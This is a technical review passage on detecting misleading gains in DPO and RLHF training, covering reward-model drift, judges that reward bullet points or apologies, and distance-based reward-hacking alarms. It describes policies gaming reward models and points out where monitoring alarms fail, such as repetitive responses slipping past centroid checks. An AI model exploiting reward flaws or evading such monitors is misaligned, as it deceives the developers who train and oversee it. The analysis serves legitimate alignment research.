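Predicting the size of a gain is useful only if the gain is real. Developers usually track training with a proxy, a number that is easier to collect than the quality they want. A gain is misleading if the proxy improves while an independent measure, one not used in training, stays flat or falls. With DPO, the proxy may be the reward margin ($\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios) or the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin. With RLHF, it is usually the reward model's score. A judge's win rate can be either the proxy or the independent measure. It is a fairly independent check on a DPO loss, but a proxy if the developer wants correct answers and the judge favours confident ones.

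Two gaps could warn of misleading gains. The gap between the preference data and the starting policy affects what the policy can learn from the pairs, and the developer can measure it before training. The gap between the data and the policy being trained changes with every update, and it affects whether a reward model fitted to the data still scores the policy's responses correctly. If the starting policy generated all the responses in the dataset, the first gap is zero, but the second can still become large during training.

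### Better rankings, worse answers

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. (Tang and colleagues instead counted a pair as correct if training had shifted the policy towards the chosen response.) On one validation set, four preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, ranked 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly. Averaging the log-probabilities over length raised this to 53% or 54%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

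They also calculated how well an ideally trained policy would do. They used the same ideal margin $\delta^*$ as Yang and colleagues, but worked out each difference in reward from the share of judges who preferred the chosen response. With length averaging and the median $\beta$ they tried, the ideal accuracy was 97% or 98% for three of the models and 73% for Gemma 7B. These figures may be too high, because the calculation treats unanimity as near certainty, even though a few judges can agree by chance.

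The DPO loss can fall substantially while the policy still ranks a pair wrongly. Suppose the starting policy gives the rejected response $e^c$ times the probability of the chosen one. The pair's loss starts at 0.69, as it does for every pair, and the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once that loss falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$, this threshold is 0.31 for $c=10$ and 0.007 for $c=50$, so in the second case the policy would still favor the rejected response at a loss of 0.01. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point.

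The policy may never write either of the responses it ranks wrongly, so a wrong ranking isn't itself a misleading gain. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare the trained model's responses to 500 prompts with the starting model's. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting values, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs kept improving. The fall is weak evidence, because the win rate varied by only about three points over the whole run and its standard error is about two points.

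The pattern is clearer in a second experiment. They trained nine models, varying the reference policy's influence on the loss from none to double. Win rates ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, and again the two measures rose together only among models that had stayed close to where they started.

These experiments measure the distance between the trained and starting weights. The gap between the data and the starting policy is fixed for the whole run, so it can't show when the win rate will change direction.

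*Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a newer case on the same dialogue data. As the policy's KL divergence from the reference grew, DPO's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate peaked and then declined. In an RLHF run, reward and win rate rose together. Both runs presumably began with the same gap between data and policy, yet only DPO produced a misleading gain. Before its win rate declined, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same KL divergence, so the data were useful up to a point.

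### When the policy leaves its reward model behind

Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the stored data. Ackermann and colleagues explain why more data from the starting policy doesn't solve the problem. If a reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the approximation that works best for the starting policy's responses. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation would usually be better, even with unlimited data.

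Their remedy, reweighting the old pairs to resemble pairs from the current policy, raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarisation from 62.9% to 73.6%. But the method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training reached 59.6%, changing only the penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Changing the penalty alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain, without any correction to the reward model.

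In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) directly measured a reward model's accuracy as the policy changed. They trained the reward model on 50,000 pairs, then froze it and used it to label new pairs from the current policy for DPO. Four tasks had a known true reward, such as the number of words used from a list of 30 or the accuracy of each step in a calculation. On most tasks, the reward model's agreement with the true reward fell as the policy trained, and at some points it was right only about 50% of the time.

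Harder pairs can't explain the whole fall, because a reward model that Singhal and colleagues kept updating with a few new labels didn't lose accuracy. The policies in that experiment had only 125 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Updating helped less in a more realistic test with Llama 2 7B, UltraFeedback prompts and a strong reward model called Eurus as the true reward. The policy trained with the updated reward model scored higher on Eurus than the one trained with a fixed reward model, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was lower, at 6.3% against 10.4%. Singhal and colleagues note that Eurus and AlpacaEval don't necessarily reward the same things. Keeping the reward model up to date with the policy can't help if the labels favor the wrong qualities.

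### How much accuracy does a shift cost?

An earlier experiment changed the text but did not involve a policy. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated English summarisation prompts, responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and gave them to a reward model trained on the English versions. The calibration error is the average difference between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right. The last column shows how well a simple detector separated the translated examples from the originals, where 0.5 is chance.

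| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Shifted responses did more harm than shifted prompts, which supports comparing responses to the same prompt. But the size of the gap predicted the harm poorly. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by only 6.6 points, even though a classifier could tell French from English almost perfectly, which means the total variation distance between original and translated responses is close to 1.

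Calibration error can rise and then fall as responses move further from the training data. When LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words, a few changes made the reward model overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With many changes, its confidence fell too, and the calibration error became smaller than on the original text. A response only slightly outside the training data may therefore be more misleading than one far outside it, but a distance threshold would flag the farther one first.

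The detector in the table uses only the reward model's two scores for a pair, $r_0$ and $r_1$:

$$-\log\big(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\big)$$

A high value means that both scores are low, which the detector uses as a sign of unfamiliar text. The detector would be poor at warning of misleading gains during RLHF. Training raises the policy's rewards, so it would score responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model as more familiar.

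A reward can also stay close to true accuracy when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on questions with an answer key, using a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct as the reward. It then compared reward with correctness on all 25,600 answers from each run. The average calibrated reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, even though the judge had not seen this policy's answers during calibration. But the run was short, and the task has definite right answers. In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that many reward models still lose accuracy when questions change in subject or difficulty, or when the reasoning is laid out differently.

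### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Two judges can look equally good on stored pairs but have opposite effects on a policy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B twice in the same setup, once with Qwen3-14B as the judge and once with RRM-32B, a specialised judge. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, the first policy kept improving while the second policy's scores collapsed.

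Lai and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the judge's reasoning for each correct choice matched a reference explanation.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

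In one of their examples, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained with that judge could earn reward by adding bullet points. Comparing responses before training would not reveal the judge's reasons, though a two-sample test might later detect the extra bullet points.

Another possible cause is that Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that RLHF results depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same line of models. This suggests that closeness between the two models matters, which doesn't require any gap in the data.

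A reward model's accuracy on stored pairs is a limited guide to how good the trained policy will be. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models didn't produce better policies. *RewardBench 2* notes that another factor is how widely the scores vary across the policy's responses to a prompt.

### Distances that detect hacked responses

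In reward hacking, a policy earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The usual warning sign is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that severe hacking routinely occurs even under strict KL limits.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built an alarm from a different distance. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers $s$, and its training penalises information that doesn't help to predict preferences. They collect these lists for the starting policy's responses, compute the mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measure how far each new response lies from them:

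$$D^2 = (s-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-m)$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference against the usual variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has a standard deviation of 10. A change of 1 is ten standard deviations in the first and a tenth of one in the second. Euclidean distance treats the two changes as equal. In the comparison by Miao and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, while Euclidean and cosine distance did not.

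An alarm based on these distances flags every response that lies further out than about 99% of the starting policy's responses, so it would flag about 1% of responses from an unchanged policy. In training runs with a standard reward model on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the flagged share stayed low at first and later rose sharply. The policies' win rates also fell late in training.

This is the best evidence that a measured gap can warn of misleading gains, but it has limits. The alarm compares responses with those of the starting policy, so it would not detect a mismatch between that policy and the preference data. It also requires InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's representations didn't reliably correspond to hacking. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked based on signs such as excessive caution, repetition and straying off topic, so the alarm may work less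 well for flaws that GPT-4 doesn't recognise.

The policy's hidden states may also help detect misleading gains. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to overrate apologies. For each of several prompts, the study took eight responses that exploited this flaw and eight normal ones. The hidden states were less similar between the two groups than within each group. MMD makes the same comparison, so a developer could try it with a kernel on hidden states, using the starting policy's responses as the normal group. A large value would show that the policy had changed, but the developer would still have to read the responses to learn whether it had improved.

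### When the closer policy does worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that policies that stayed closer to the reward model's training data hacked more, the opposite of what would be expected if distance from that data caused hacking. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference. They also trained three small reward models on the same dataset. They then trained each policy further on school mathematics problems, using the three reward models' average score as the reward and the share of correct answers as the independent measure.

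| $\beta$ | Distance from the reward model's data | Disagreement between reward models | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The distance is measured as the cosine distance between a response's hidden state in one reward model and the centroid, which is the average hidden state of a sample of UltraFeedback responses. As $\beta$ rose, the policies' responses moved closer to the centroid, but the reward models disagreed more and the hacking score increased.

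All the rank correlations are 1 or −1, but they come from only three settings. Three unrelated numbers fall into a given order one time in six, so the correlations can't reach the 5% significance level that Sahoo and colleagues claim.

The hacking score is also doubtful. At each step, Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtract the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and add up only the positive differences. The differences were mostly negative, so accuracy had grown more than reward relative to the start. At the lowest $\beta$ they reached about −3 million, probably because the first accuracy measurement was zero. The formula would then divide later accuracies by a constant of about $10^{-7}$, and an accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. The value of $\beta$ also set the strength of the penalty in the second round, so the three runs differed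 in more than their starting policies.

The paper's explanation is that a high $\beta$ makes responses less varied, but the three policies had almost the same entropy, 0.81 to 0.82. The paper's proof also contradicts this explanation, since it shows that entropy rises with $\beta$. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that staying close causes hacking.

It does illustrate a real weakness of centroid distances. If $h$ is a response's hidden state and $m$ is the centroid, the average squared distance has two parts:

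$$\mathbb{E}\|h-m\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}h - m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|h-\mathbb{E}h\|^2$$

The second part is the variety of the policy's responses, so a policy can move closer to the centroid just by becoming repetitive. Suppose the training responses have ten independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy that matches this distribution has an average squared distance of 10 from the centroid. A repetitive policy with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 has an average of 0.1, even though it matches the data less well.

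The reward model may also have been trained on few responses near the centroid. In this example, only about one training response in 5,800 lies within a distance of 1 of the centroid, but nearly all the repetitive policy's responses do. If half the training responses were formal letters and half were jokes, the centroid would resemble neither.

A two-sample test can detect this. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of $\sqrt{10}$, the squared MMD between the repetitive policy and the training responses is 0.16, because the policy's responses are much more similar to each other than the training responses are. A classifier would also separate the two almost perfectly. MMD with a linear kernel would be zero, since it compares only averages. The alarm by Miao and colleagues could miss the problem too, because it flags only unusually large distances, so a developer who uses it should also watch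 for unusually small ones.

### Using a gap as an alarm

RLHF is supposed to change the policy, so a two-sample test between the policy's responses and the preference data will eventually reject the null hypothesis even in a healthy run. The size and timing of the change are more useful than the test result. A developer could track MMD or Mahalanobis distance at each checkpoint, compare the curve with those from runs that turned out well, and pay for new labels when the distance rises suddenly. This could catch a policy that has drifted into unfamiliar responses or become repetitive. It would miss a reward model that is wrong about familiar responses, such as one that has always overrated long responses.

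The developer can use new labels from the original judge to check whether the drift has made the reward model less accurate. The developer needs about 600 labelled pairs from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in the translation experiment, from 72.3% to 65.7%, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is few enough to repeat the check several times during training.

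The policy needs a separate test, because a reward model can agree with its judge while both are wrong. The most reliable test uses problems with known answers, where they exist. For other tasks, a judge from another model family can reveal a gain that depends on one judge's preferences.

Human ratings need the same caution. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which people rated a model much higher after RLHF, although its answers were correct no more often than before, and sometimes less often. The reward model had learned from human preferences, so people making the same kind of quick judgement were likely to share its mistakes. Raters provide a more independent test when they have the correct answer or enough time to check each claim.
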